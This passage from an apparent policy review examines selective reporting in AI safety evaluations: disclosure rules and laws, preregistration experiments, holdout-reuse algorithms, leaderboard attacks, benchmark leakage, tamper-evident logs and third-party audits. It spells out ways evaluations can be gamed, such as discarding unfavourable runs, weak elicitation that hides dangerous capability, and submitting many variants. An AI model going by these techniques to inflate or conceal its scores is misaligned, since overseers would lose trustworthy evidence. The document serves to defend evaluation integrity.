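For eight of the 18 categories of information, including the models tested and the main findings, how much is disclosed may depend on the results. If a test finds a serious weakness that an attacker could exploit, the evaluator may have to keep even the model's name private. The reason is sound, but to outsiders this looks the same as selective reporting, because in both cases the evaluator withholds a bad result.

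Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Such a claim gives attackers less to use, and outsiders need the details to check it. More openness would also help with weak elicitation, since developers would have to show how much effort went into a reassuring result. The experts disagree about publishing elicitation methods. The forum suggests that developers could at least disclose the hours spent on elicitation, which would let readers compare the effort on different models without learning the techniques.

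A registered plan could help readers distinguish legitimate secrecy from selective reporting. Before the test, the evaluator can usually publish the research question, the general method and the decision rule, since no dangerous finding exists yet. The evaluator can also say who will receive the full results and what it will publish whatever the outcome, such as an overall risk level. The forum itself expects developers to publish a general risk level even after a model crosses a threshold. Without a commitment to publish something in every case, attackers could infer from silence after a registered test that the evaluator had found something.

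The forum suggests sharing specific weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A plan could set a date for reviewing the restriction, so that it does not become permanent by neglect.

### Official guidance and law

Governments have so far relied on general frameworks and reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2). Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act.

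| Text | Before testing or release | Reporting | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Define the objective, then choose a benchmark that fits it | Advice on analyzing and reporting results | Nobody, as use is voluntary | Initial public draft; comments closed on March 31, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Write a framework with risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk | Report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Published in July 2025; voluntary to sign |
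| California's act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Public summary of risk assessments when a new frontier model is released | State attorney general | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's act | Publish a safety framework | Disclosures to the public and the state | A new state office and the attorney general | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

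None of these texts requires a developer to register an analysis plan for each evaluation or to publish a list of every test it ran. NIST describes its aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility. Choosing the objective before the benchmark supports validity, but evaluators can follow this advice without leaving a dated record.

The EU Code goes further on test quality. According to Carro and colleagues, it requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk, with designs informed by independent sources. Two members of their team work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity and PREP-Eval is not EU policy. The risk tiers in a signatory's framework resemble a registered decision rule, because the company sets them before it has the new model's results. But the tiers usually don't specify the prompts, scaffold or scoring, and the company can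 revise the framework between models.

The AI Office receives a fuller report than readers of a public system card do, and it can ask questions. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on August 2, 2026. It could ask a developer for the evaluations behind a claim, but officials may not ask for a test if they don't know it took place.

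California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that ran five tests, failed one and described the other four as its complete results might break this rule. The case against it would be harder to make if it summarized the four tests without claiming they were all it ran. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. This preserves the unredacted report, but not necessarily the results of tests that were never in it.

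New York's legislature came closer to requiring a test log. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a model, in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Even the original wording covered only tests "used" in an assessment, so a developer could have argued that it didn't have to keep records of discarded runs.

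## Preregistered AI evaluations and tests of registration itself

Before a regulator asks developers to register their evaluation plans, it would help to know whether such plans reduce selective reporting in studies of language models. The only direct evidence so far seems to be one experiment, published in June 2026, in which Thomas and colleagues tested their proposal to register a study for a model that has not yet been released. Two other projects, one on scaffolds and one on judge models, documented in detail what happened to their registered plans.

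### Two questions with known answers

Thomas and colleagues imagined two researchers who each want a particular result and keep adjusting a language model until they get it. The first wants to show that AI wrote many peer reviews. The model labels 100 reviews from 2020 as human or AI, but AI writing tools were not yet widely available then, so it should label none of them AI. The second wants to show that a diet program works. The model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day on which the person ate fewer calories. Nobody in the data had started a program between the two days, so the model should pick the second day about half the time.

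The team counted a result as a hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, under 11 configurations of prompt and settings. Some were plain, while others added leading hints or worked examples, raised the temperature, or sent ten items at once. Whenever a configuration produced a hack on one model, the team checked whether it also produced one on the next model released.

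Most hacks failed on the next model, in 17 of 23 cases in the review task (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%) and 32 of 44 in the diet task (73%, 95% interval 58% to 84%).

These counts include models that were already public when the team registered its own plan on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model released after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and six of the seven failed on Grok. GPT-5.4 was so new that the registration did not list it among the pilot models, which leaves some doubt about whether the comparison should start there. Starting from the last listed model, GPT-5.3 Chat, would not weaken the result, since the published scores show five hacks and all five fail on Grok.

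A researcher who knows the rule might choose the configuration more carefully. Thomas and colleagues simulated one researcher who registers the configuration that scored highest on the latest model, and another who registers the one that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed in every case. When they looked at each company's models separately, at least half failed, though some of those groups were very small.

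The protocol requires researchers to wait for the next eligible model. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the wait averaged 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3 days. That delay is short for an academic but long for a government tester who receives a model a week before release.

The protocol does not stop anyone from registering many plans in private. On Grok 4.20, three of the 11 configurations crossed the threshold in the diet task and two did in the review task. A researcher who had registered all 11 separately could have reported a false finding in either task and shown a correctly dated plan for it. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that another registry, the Open Science Framework, eventually makes plans public. These measures make this harder, but a determined team can word its plans differently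 or use several registries.

### How much of this is chance

The 53% threshold is low for a sample of 100. If a model picked days by tossing a fair coin, it would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. A hack that worked only by luck would therefore fail about 69% of the time on a new set of diaries, even with the same model. We would expect about 14 of the 44 hacks in the diet task to survive by chance, and 12 did.

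This comparison is only approximate, because Thomas and colleagues gave every model the same 100 pairs, and good models tend to give the same answers. The published scores allow another check that does not depend on coin tosses. If hacks were real and transferable, a configuration that worked on one model should be more likely to work on the next than one that failed.

| | Review task | Diet task |
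|---|---|---|
| Valid results that crossed the threshold | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Crossed on the next model, after crossing on the previous one | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Crossed on the next model, after failing on the previous one | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

In the diet task, success on one model was almost no help in predicting success on the next. Most of the 44 hacks were probably small fluctuations that didn't need a protocol to stop them. Thomas and colleagues note that an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and they chose a lower threshold so that small shifts would register. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas about eight would be expected to in 184 independent tests of a fair coin.

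A closer look at the 12 surviving hacks points the same way. Ten of them came from two configurations. One used worked examples. The other used the plain prompt with a setting that restricts the model to its likeliest words, and it carried over in five of seven cases. At a temperature of zero a model already picks the likeliest word, so that setting should change very little, yet all five hacks with the unmodified plain prompt failed on the next model. (Singling out two configurations after seeing the scores is itself a forking path, so nobody should rely on this pattern without a new test.)

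The review task gives better evidence for the protocol. Every "AI" label in that task is an error by the model, and the error rate was sometimes high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 11% to 13% of the human reviews as AI when it received them ten at a time. It would almost certainly have done the same with new reviews, but the next model with valid answers made no such errors.

By the same reasoning, if each model's measured error rate was its true one, about 18 of the 23 hacks would survive a fresh sample of 100 reviews on the same model. This is somewhat too high, because some configurations crossed the threshold partly by luck. But even if the ten with measured error rates of exactly 3% had true rates of 1%, about 13 would survive. Only six survived the change of model. So waiting for a new model probably adds protection where a configuration exploits a real weakness of the old one. Where the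 hack is mostly noise, new data on the old model would work about as well, without the wait.

Thomas and colleagues could settle this by rerunning each hacked configuration on the same model with new items. They made a similar comparison, but only for real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day was truly lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs, then measured how often a model confirmed an effect that the previous model had found. The next model confirmed it about as often as the same model did on resampled diaries. The protocol therefore doesn't seem to hide real effects, although overlapping error bars are weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

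Neither task represents a developer that hopes to find nothing. Both imagined researchers wanted a positive result, and the power check assumed a researcher who wanted the truth. The experiment did not test whether a prompt chosen to conceal a real effect on one model would also conceal it on the next, which is the version of the question that matters most for tests of dangerous capability.

### When the next model is the developer's own

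The protocol works for outsiders because they cannot test the next model until its release. A developer can test intermediate versions for months before then. If the developer registers a plan the week before release, the confirmatory model is not yet public, but the staff may already have run the registered prompt on the previous week's version.

A company's successive models may also respond more similarly than models from different companies. In the scores that Thomas and colleagues published, one leading prompt described AI detection as promising and gave the model rules for handling unclear evidence. It crossed the threshold on five OpenAI models in a row, from GPT-5 Chat to GPT-5.4, at rates of 3% to 8%, but failed on GPT-5.5 at 1%. This streak is mostly hidden in the main analysis, which compares models in order of release, because other companies' models came out in between. Comparing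 each model only with the same company's next one, 9 of 20 hacks in the review task carry over, against 6 of 23 in the main analysis. These numbers are small, and the difference in the diet task is even smaller (9 of 28, against 12 of 44). Two versions from the same training run are presumably more alike than two products released months apart.

A stricter version of the rule can apply to developers. The team would have to register before it had any version worth testing, perhaps at the start of the final training run. The plan would have to define the confirmatory model by an event that outsiders can observe, such as the first release to customers. Otherwise, the developer could see a bad score and then claim that the version had only been a candidate. If the team ran the registered test on any earlier version, it would have to publish those scores as well.

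Early registration still leaves a problem that Thomas and colleagues did not face, since they could change the prompt but had no influence over how xAI trained Grok. A developer that has registered 600 harmful requests can train its model on very similar ones. This may make the model safer, as intended, but it may also raise the score much more than it improves the model's behavior elsewhere. The registration date doesn't show which has happened, so the developer would need test items that its training staff have never seen.

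An outside evaluator is closer to the position the protocol assumes. A government institute could register a plan that applies to the next model a given company submits, and draw new items at the same time. This would give it the protection of both new data and a new model, without having to wait after receiving access.

### Five predictions about scaffolds

Gringras's scaffold experiment, described earlier, shows what registration did in one real safety evaluation. Before collecting the main data, Gringras deposited the hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring rules and the margin for calling two scores equivalent. The plan included five directional predictions, and the March and October 2026 versions of the paper report what happened to them.

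| Prediction | March version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| A critic makes models less sycophantic | Confirmed, by 2.1 points | Confirmed, by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds make models choose "unknown" more often on the bias test | Not confirmed | True of the critic but not of ReAct, so not confirmed |
| A critic leads to more needless refusals | Wrong direction: 13.9%, against 16.1% without it | Right direction but not significant: 32.0%, against 30.9% |
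| No scaffold affects TruthfulQA | Wrong: map-reduce lowered the score by 19.5 points | Wrong: map-reduce lowered it by 19.3 points |
| Safety falls steadily as scaffolds get more complex | A sudden drop with map-reduce in place of a steady fall | Same |

Gringras's forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, counts three of the five as failures (the last three in the table) and lists them under the heading "Where I was wrong". It credits registration with preventing the story from being quietly rearranged afterwards. That is plausible, because TruthfulQA was expected to show no effect but had the largest drop. Without a dated plan, an author could easily have presented that drop as the effect the study had set out to find.

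The registered margin also kept the conclusion from changing when the data and scoring were corrected. In March, overall safety was 0.6 points lower with the critic, which was not statistically significant (p = .066). In October, after the corrections, it was 0.8 points lower, which was significant (p = .017). Relying on significance alone would have meant reversing the conclusion, but both differences fall within the registered 2-point margin.

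Gringras also went back to the plan's method for scoring refusals, so *Safety Under Scaffolding* now uses a judge model instead of the earlier keyword rule.

### What the registrations missed

Registering the plan did not ensure that the study measured what it was supposed to. Gringras began collecting data for the sycophancy test with questions about a model's knowledge of itself, which have little to do with flattering a user. An addendum replaced them with opinion questions. The replacement was clearly right, and readers can see it in the addendum. But data collection had already started, so readers can be less sure that the new test was chosen independently of the results than that the unchanged parts of the plan were.

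The list of deviations was also unreliable. The March version lists, among other deviations, that the ReAct scaffold had no tools and that the critic could trigger two rounds of revision. According to the October version, the scaffold had the three registered tools and the model could revise its answer once, both as planned. Both versions report the same number of collected answers, so the error was probably in the list and not in the experiment. Such errors make it even harder to check a paper against its registration.

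Gringras registered a specification curve, which displays results under all defensible choices, with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the study ran a main curve of 18 and an exploratory one of 384. The registration listed 29 kinds of choices, and the main curve varies three of them. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 main specifications, but these leave out most of the planned variations.

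The experiment on prompt wording had its own registration, which listed four predictions and called for new test items. But all 600 items used also appear in the main dataset. The analysis includes records that the plan would have excluded, and Gringras never ran the registered tests. The October version therefore rightly calls the results descriptive. They may still be right, since the most forceful wording moved all six models in the same direction on each benchmark, but they lack the protection that registration was meant to give.

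The largest correction concerns the experiment that compared multiple-choice questions with free answers. The forum post described it as a separately preregistered confirmatory experiment and said that 18 checks, specified in advance, had produced 15 passes, three partial passes and no failures. The October version labels the experiment exploratory, with a design that Gringras froze before running it. It also withdraws the tally:

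- For eight of the checks, on scoring and evasive answers, no record establishes that Gringras set the pass criteria in advance.
- Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the experiment, carried out five of the scoring checks, and no human reviewed its verdicts.
- One check used answers from the main dataset, so it could not validate the scoring of the free answers at all.

A frozen design is better than none, because it prevents a researcher from dropping an inconvenient benchmark or adding models until the result looks good. But it does not specify what would count as failure, which the 18 checks had seemed to do. The word "preregistered" in a title or summary can therefore cover several components with very different histories, so readers need to know the status of each.

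None of this suggests bad faith. Gringras published the failed predictions, released the code and then published corrections that weakened some of the study's most striking claims. Developers rarely scrutinize their own system cards that closely. The plan itself exposed few of the technical faults. Manual checks found the parser errors, and a team can do those just as well without preregistration.

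### A study stopped by its own thresholds

A registered plan can also stop a study before it answers its question. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether one language model can predict from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer will be correct. They first had to show that the observing model gave consistent readings. They set the required level of consistency in advance and ruled out later repairs, and both attempts failed to meet it.

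In the first attempt, the observer ranked four candidate solutions to each problem, and the team compared repeated rankings made within the same period. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40, while the plan required 0.90. In the second attempt, the observer ranked ten candidates, and the team sent the same requests again the next day. Agreement was 0.78, while the plan required 0.99. By then the team had made 52,988 requests.

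Every request arrived, every reply had the right form, and the provider's records showed no change in the model. Zhu and Zhang trace the failure to three causes. First, the observer's answers depended heavily on which letter stood for "correct". Second, the differences between candidates were far smaller than the random variation in the scores. Third, the same input did not always produce the same output because of how providers batch requests.

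Further registered tests showed that this last problem is hard to avoid. Agreement was almost the same on the same day (0.805) as on different days (0.800), so the cause was not just a change to the model overnight. Four providers had similar problems, with median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. Running a model on the team's own hardware, with software designed to remove the effect of batching, helped only when the server was lightly loaded. Disagreement rose more than eightfold under a heavy load.

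Registration worked as intended here, but the study's original question went unanswered. A team with no fixed threshold could have called 0.78 acceptable and published a finding about partial solutions. Zhu and Zhang instead published the failure. They had fixed the threshold at 0.99 before they knew how to choose one, and they estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown that it was unattainable.

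Naming the judge model and its version in a safety benchmark's plan therefore does not fully determine the scores. The problem is usually milder than in this study, which Zhu and Zhang describe as close to a worst case. Ranking ten nearly equal candidates magnifies small fluctuations, while deciding whether a reply is a refusal often does not. When Gringras had the same judge rescore 10,870 refusal labels, 98.3% stayed the same. If most of the 1.7% that changed went in one direction, they would matter for a claimed improvement of one or two points.

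Before registering, a team can measure the judge's consistency by sending it an earlier model's replies twice and counting how often its verdicts differ. From this pilot, the team learns how large a difference the judge can reliably detect. The team learns nothing about how the new model will score, so it can't use the pilot to pick a favorable specification.

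## Other commitment devices and the evidence for them

A developer that holds both the model and the test can run the test as often as it likes before registering a plan. An outsider can prevent this by keeping the test items hidden and returning only scores. A held-out test set works well for the first score, but each further score reveals a little about the hidden items, and a developer that keeps adjusting its model in response will slowly fit the model to those items.

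*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much a participant can learn from the scores. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A participant submits 1,000 sheets of random answers and keeps the half or so that score above 50%, which average about 50.6%. The participant then answers each question by majority vote among these sheets, which combines their small advantages. The final sheet scores about 61% on this test and 50% on new questions. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

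### Limiting what each score gives away

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets analysts reuse a holdout many times. Analysts can examine the training set freely, but they can access the holdout only through a program, which they query for averages such as a model's accuracy.

1. The program computes the average on both sets.
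2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold *T*, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with some noise added, and takes one unit from a budget *B*.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record. If no single item has much influence on the answers, the analyst cannot tailor a model to individual items. Dwork and colleagues proved that if fewer than *B* queries overfit the training set, then with probability at least 1 − β, up to *m* answers will all lie within τ of their true values. This guarantee requires a holdout of roughly *B* × ln(*m*/β)/τ² items, or fewer when *B* is large. Because the required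 size grows only with the logarithm of *m*, an analyst can ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

They also tested the algorithm on pure noise. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and built a simple classifier from them. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When the team planted some real correlations, the analyst could still find them using Thresholdout.

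The proof's constants require about 70 million held-out items for 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for practical use and ran their experiment with looser ones. Evaluators with a 1,000-item safety benchmark could use the algorithm as a sensible precaution but could not claim the guarantee.

The Ladder is simpler because it tracks only the best score so far. Its host chooses a step size η and handles each submission as follows:

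1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a step of 2 points, the best score can improve only about 50 times, however many models a participant submits, so the published scores reveal little about the test items. Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions on a test of n items, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. But participants learn almost nothing about a submission that fails to improve the best score. The bound is again too loose for small tests, since it requires more than 40,000 items to guarantee a best score within 10 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions.

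For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best so far. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, this version's scores showed only a small bias, while scores from the method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, became badly inflated. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is attacking the test.

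A participant can evade the Ladder by opening several accounts, though contest rules usually forbid it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI developer might get the same effect through contractors or subsidiaries, so the host would need to know who was behind each submission.

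Safety evaluations also tend to report many scores, which weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a model can be the best under one weighting of the criteria and mediocre under another. Each weighting has its own record, so more submissions beat a record and trigger feedback. They proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed in the worst case grows only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the required size grows with √k, as it does when the host answers every query in full.

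To test this on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They built thousands of "routers" that sent each question to one of two models according to a random rule, then combined the successful routers by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. The final router never came first on held-out items, but it came first on the reused items in 49% of trials with overall records and 95% with task scores. Requiring a minimum improvement reduced these false wins. On one benchmark, with a required margin of half a point, the rate was 8% with overall records and 67% with task scores.

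This attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same weakness affects ordinary development. A host can reduce the risk by publishing the detailed scores only after a model is released.

Both algorithms correct only for luck with particular items, and not for the lasting advantage of a favorable prompt or scaffold.

### How much reuse has distorted scores

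Machine-learning researchers reused the same public test sets for years with none of these protections, which let later researchers measure the harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet.

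The newest models lost the least accuracy, although they had been through the most rounds of tuning. Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern. Each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

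*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided the problem of harder items by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random. Contestants see their score on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the winner at the end. The two scores agreed closely in most contests, and even among the best submissions they typically differed by less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had a non-random split or a very small test set. One of them used 400 items for the score shown during the contest and 100 for the final score.

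Several things may have protected those tests. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias shrinks as the number of answer classes grows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a refusal test may have only two. Safety benchmarks are also often small, so the reassuring results from image recognition may not carry over to them.

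For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 training configurations, then compared the one that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test. Choosing on the test gave a statistically significant advantage on every task, but the advantage was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the two methods reached the same test score in 48% of runs, almost always because they had picked the same configuration. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the scores matched in only 13% of runs, and for half of the models the advantage was slightly larger than the ordinary variation.

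Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test data, and Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report such tuning openly. They also warn that a model tuned this way has an advantage over one that was not, as when a developer tunes only its own model. The language models were tiny by current standards, with at most 142 million parameters, and the search of 30 configurations was modest.

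Leakage, which happens when test items enter the training data, is a more serious problem for current language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on four base models, which have had only their first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in a test called HumanEval, including a misspelling in one of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

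When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without the leak. But the exact copies leave little doubt that items leaked, and scores on leaked items are poor evidence of ability.

The same paper found signs of leakage even from tests that were supposed to be hidden. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, grades agents by rules it does not show them. An automatic judge flagged such rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output during 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. On a separate set of 89 coding tasks, changing the requirements or the starting code lowered the success rate by 13.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and by 15.8 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of that drop may have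 occurred because the changed tasks were harder, as the new images were in Recht and colleagues' study.

All of these studies measured capability, so the size of the effect on safety scores is unknown. They suggest that a host should worry more about keeping items out of training data than about rationing scores. That is difficult with a closed model, because the evaluator usually has to send the items to the developer's servers, where the developer could store them. A contract can forbid storing them, but the safest course is to write new items for each important test.

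### Publishing every run

Keeping the items secret does not stop a developer from submitting many models and announcing only the best. In their study of Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues proposed that the organizers publish every score, including those of private variants, and allow none to be withdrawn. They also proposed a publicly disclosed limit on private variants, for example three at a time per developer.

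By the earlier calculation, the best of three equally good variants scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of 27 scores about 2 above it. A limit of three variants would therefore remove more than half of this advantage, unless the developer tested all 27 in nine batches of three. Permanently publishing every score would avoid this problem, because readers could see all 27 and discount the highest.

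Arena has no such ban, so the evidence for these rules comes from elsewhere, mainly the US law on posting drug trial results. A leaderboard has less power than a drug regulator, and developers who dislike the rule can test their prototypes in private. Some developers would also object that permanent scores reveal unreleased products to competitors. The organizers could address this by publishing the scores under code names or after a delay.

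A leaderboard can enforce such a rule only for tests that it runs itself. In-house tests would need a log of every run, and any later tampering with the log would have to be visible. The standard method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing even a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches, and correcting it creates the same mismatch in the entry after that. If an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash, the developer cannot rewrite the history without being caught.

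This protects entries that exist but does nothing about a run that never entered the log. Several parties would therefore have to share the work:

- The developer's own servers would create the entries, since nobody else can see requests to an unreleased model.
- An auditor or a government institute would receive the latest hash at short intervals, perhaps every hour.
- The company that owns the computers, where it is a different company, could confirm that no servers ran outside the logged system.

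The third check would miss many evaluations. A benchmark of 1,000 short requests uses so little computing power that it can't be distinguished from ordinary traffic. An auditor who knows the test items could instead search the server logs for their text to find when the developer first ran them. A determined team could evade this search by rewording the items or running them on a copy of the model on another machine.

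*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system in which a network of outside "validators" hosts the tests. Every model takes the test in the same sealed environment, which records and signs all inputs and outputs. Each round, the organizers replace a fixed share of the questions with new ones. A prototype exists, but the paper is a position statement and does not test whether the system reduces selective reporting. The largest obstacle is probably that developers would have to let their models run, before release, in an environment they do not control.

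### Committing to a secret plan

A hash can also commit an evaluator to a plan without revealing it, which helps when the plan describes dangerous test items. The evaluator publishes the plan's hash before the test, and either publishes the plan afterwards or shows it only to an auditor. Anyone who has the file can check that its hash matches the published one. The evaluator should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed that the plan differed from an earlier one only in its threshold could hash a version with each threshold from 1% to 100% and see which one matched.

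A matching hash proves that this exact document existed when the hash was published, provided that someone trustworthy recorded the date. A developer could still publish hashes of ten plans under different names and reveal only the most flattering one, just as it could with private registrations. It could also run the benchmark first and then hash a plan that suits the result.

A registry could close the first gap by tying every hash to a named developer and model and requiring the developer to reveal all the hashed plans by a set date. Readers would then treat an unrevealed plan as an unfavorable result. Closing the second gap requires something beyond cryptography, such as new test items or a model that does not exist yet.

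Hashes may be more useful for committing to a test's materials than to its plan. In PeerBench, validators commit to hashes of the questions and answers before publication. They later reveal a random subset so others can check that nobody changed the answer key after seeing the results. An evaluator can also hash a model's weights to show that the tested version is the one the developer released. The public can check this only for models with downloadable weights. For closed models, an auditor would have to compare the tested and released weights.

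### Showing all the defensible results

A specification curve takes the opposite approach to a commitment. The team does not bind itself to one specification in advance, but reports the results of all the reasonable ones. The psychologists behind *False-Positive Psychology* later developed the method, which has these steps:

1. List every choice in the analysis and the defensible options for each.
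2. Combine the options, and remove combinations that are invalid or that merely repeat another.
3. Compute the result under each remaining specification.
4. Plot the results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one.
5. Test whether the curve as a whole could have arisen by chance.

When comparing two models, the team can carry out the last step by swapping the models' labels at random on each item, recomputing the whole curve, and repeating this several hundred times. If the new model does better under 90% of specifications in the real data, but rarely under that many in the shuffled data, chance is an unlikely explanation.

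The team can apply a different judge or a different rule for unusable replies to stored answers with little extra work, but changing the prompt or scaffold requires new answers. The invented refusal benchmark has 1,000 requests, so testing all 4,096 specifications from the first section would require up to 4.1 million replies. A random sample of 200 specifications would require at most 200,000 and would still show the spread of results well, as long as the team could not influence which ones were chosen.

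The main objection is that the team writing the list in step 1 can leave out the choice that matters most. For example, the main curve in *Safety Under Scaffolding* did not vary the answer format or the method of detecting refusals, although both had large effects elsewhere in the study.

A team can also shift the median by padding the list of prompts. Suppose one prompt gives a refusal rate of 96% and another gives 88%, so the median is 92%. If the team adds three slight rewordings of the first prompt, and each also gives 96%, the median rises to 96%. The team has still reported every result, and each prompt is defensible on its own.

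The opposite mistake is to treat all specifications as equally good. Results from a broken parser, for example, only add error to the specification curve. In tests of dangerous capability, the highest result on the curve matters most, because a median over many weak prompts can hide the one that works.

Registering the list of choices before the test prevents a team from adjusting it to the results, but the team can still write a favorable list. An outsider could write the list or add options to the developer's draft. Even a curve built from a favorable list is harder to abuse than a single number, because readers can see which choices the team varied and ask about the others.

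### Evaluators who do not gain from the result

Every device described so far works better when someone other than the developer operates it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of outside auditors who would verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could set their own metrics instead of checking the company's. This would help with poorly chosen tests, which a registered plan does not correct.

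The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they have more access and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

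Audits are limited first by access, because an auditor who receives only finished results cannot find the runs that the developer discarded. Companies have real secrets to protect, so the proposal includes measures such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive records on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. A conclusion about one version of a model can also go out of date within days, so audit reports should state the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse when those conditions change.

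An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants another contract, and the developer can look for the most lenient auditor. A company that privately hired five auditors and published only the most favorable report would be reporting selectively, as if it had run an evaluation five times and published the best result. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping. They also call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Under their proposal, a nonprofit body with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

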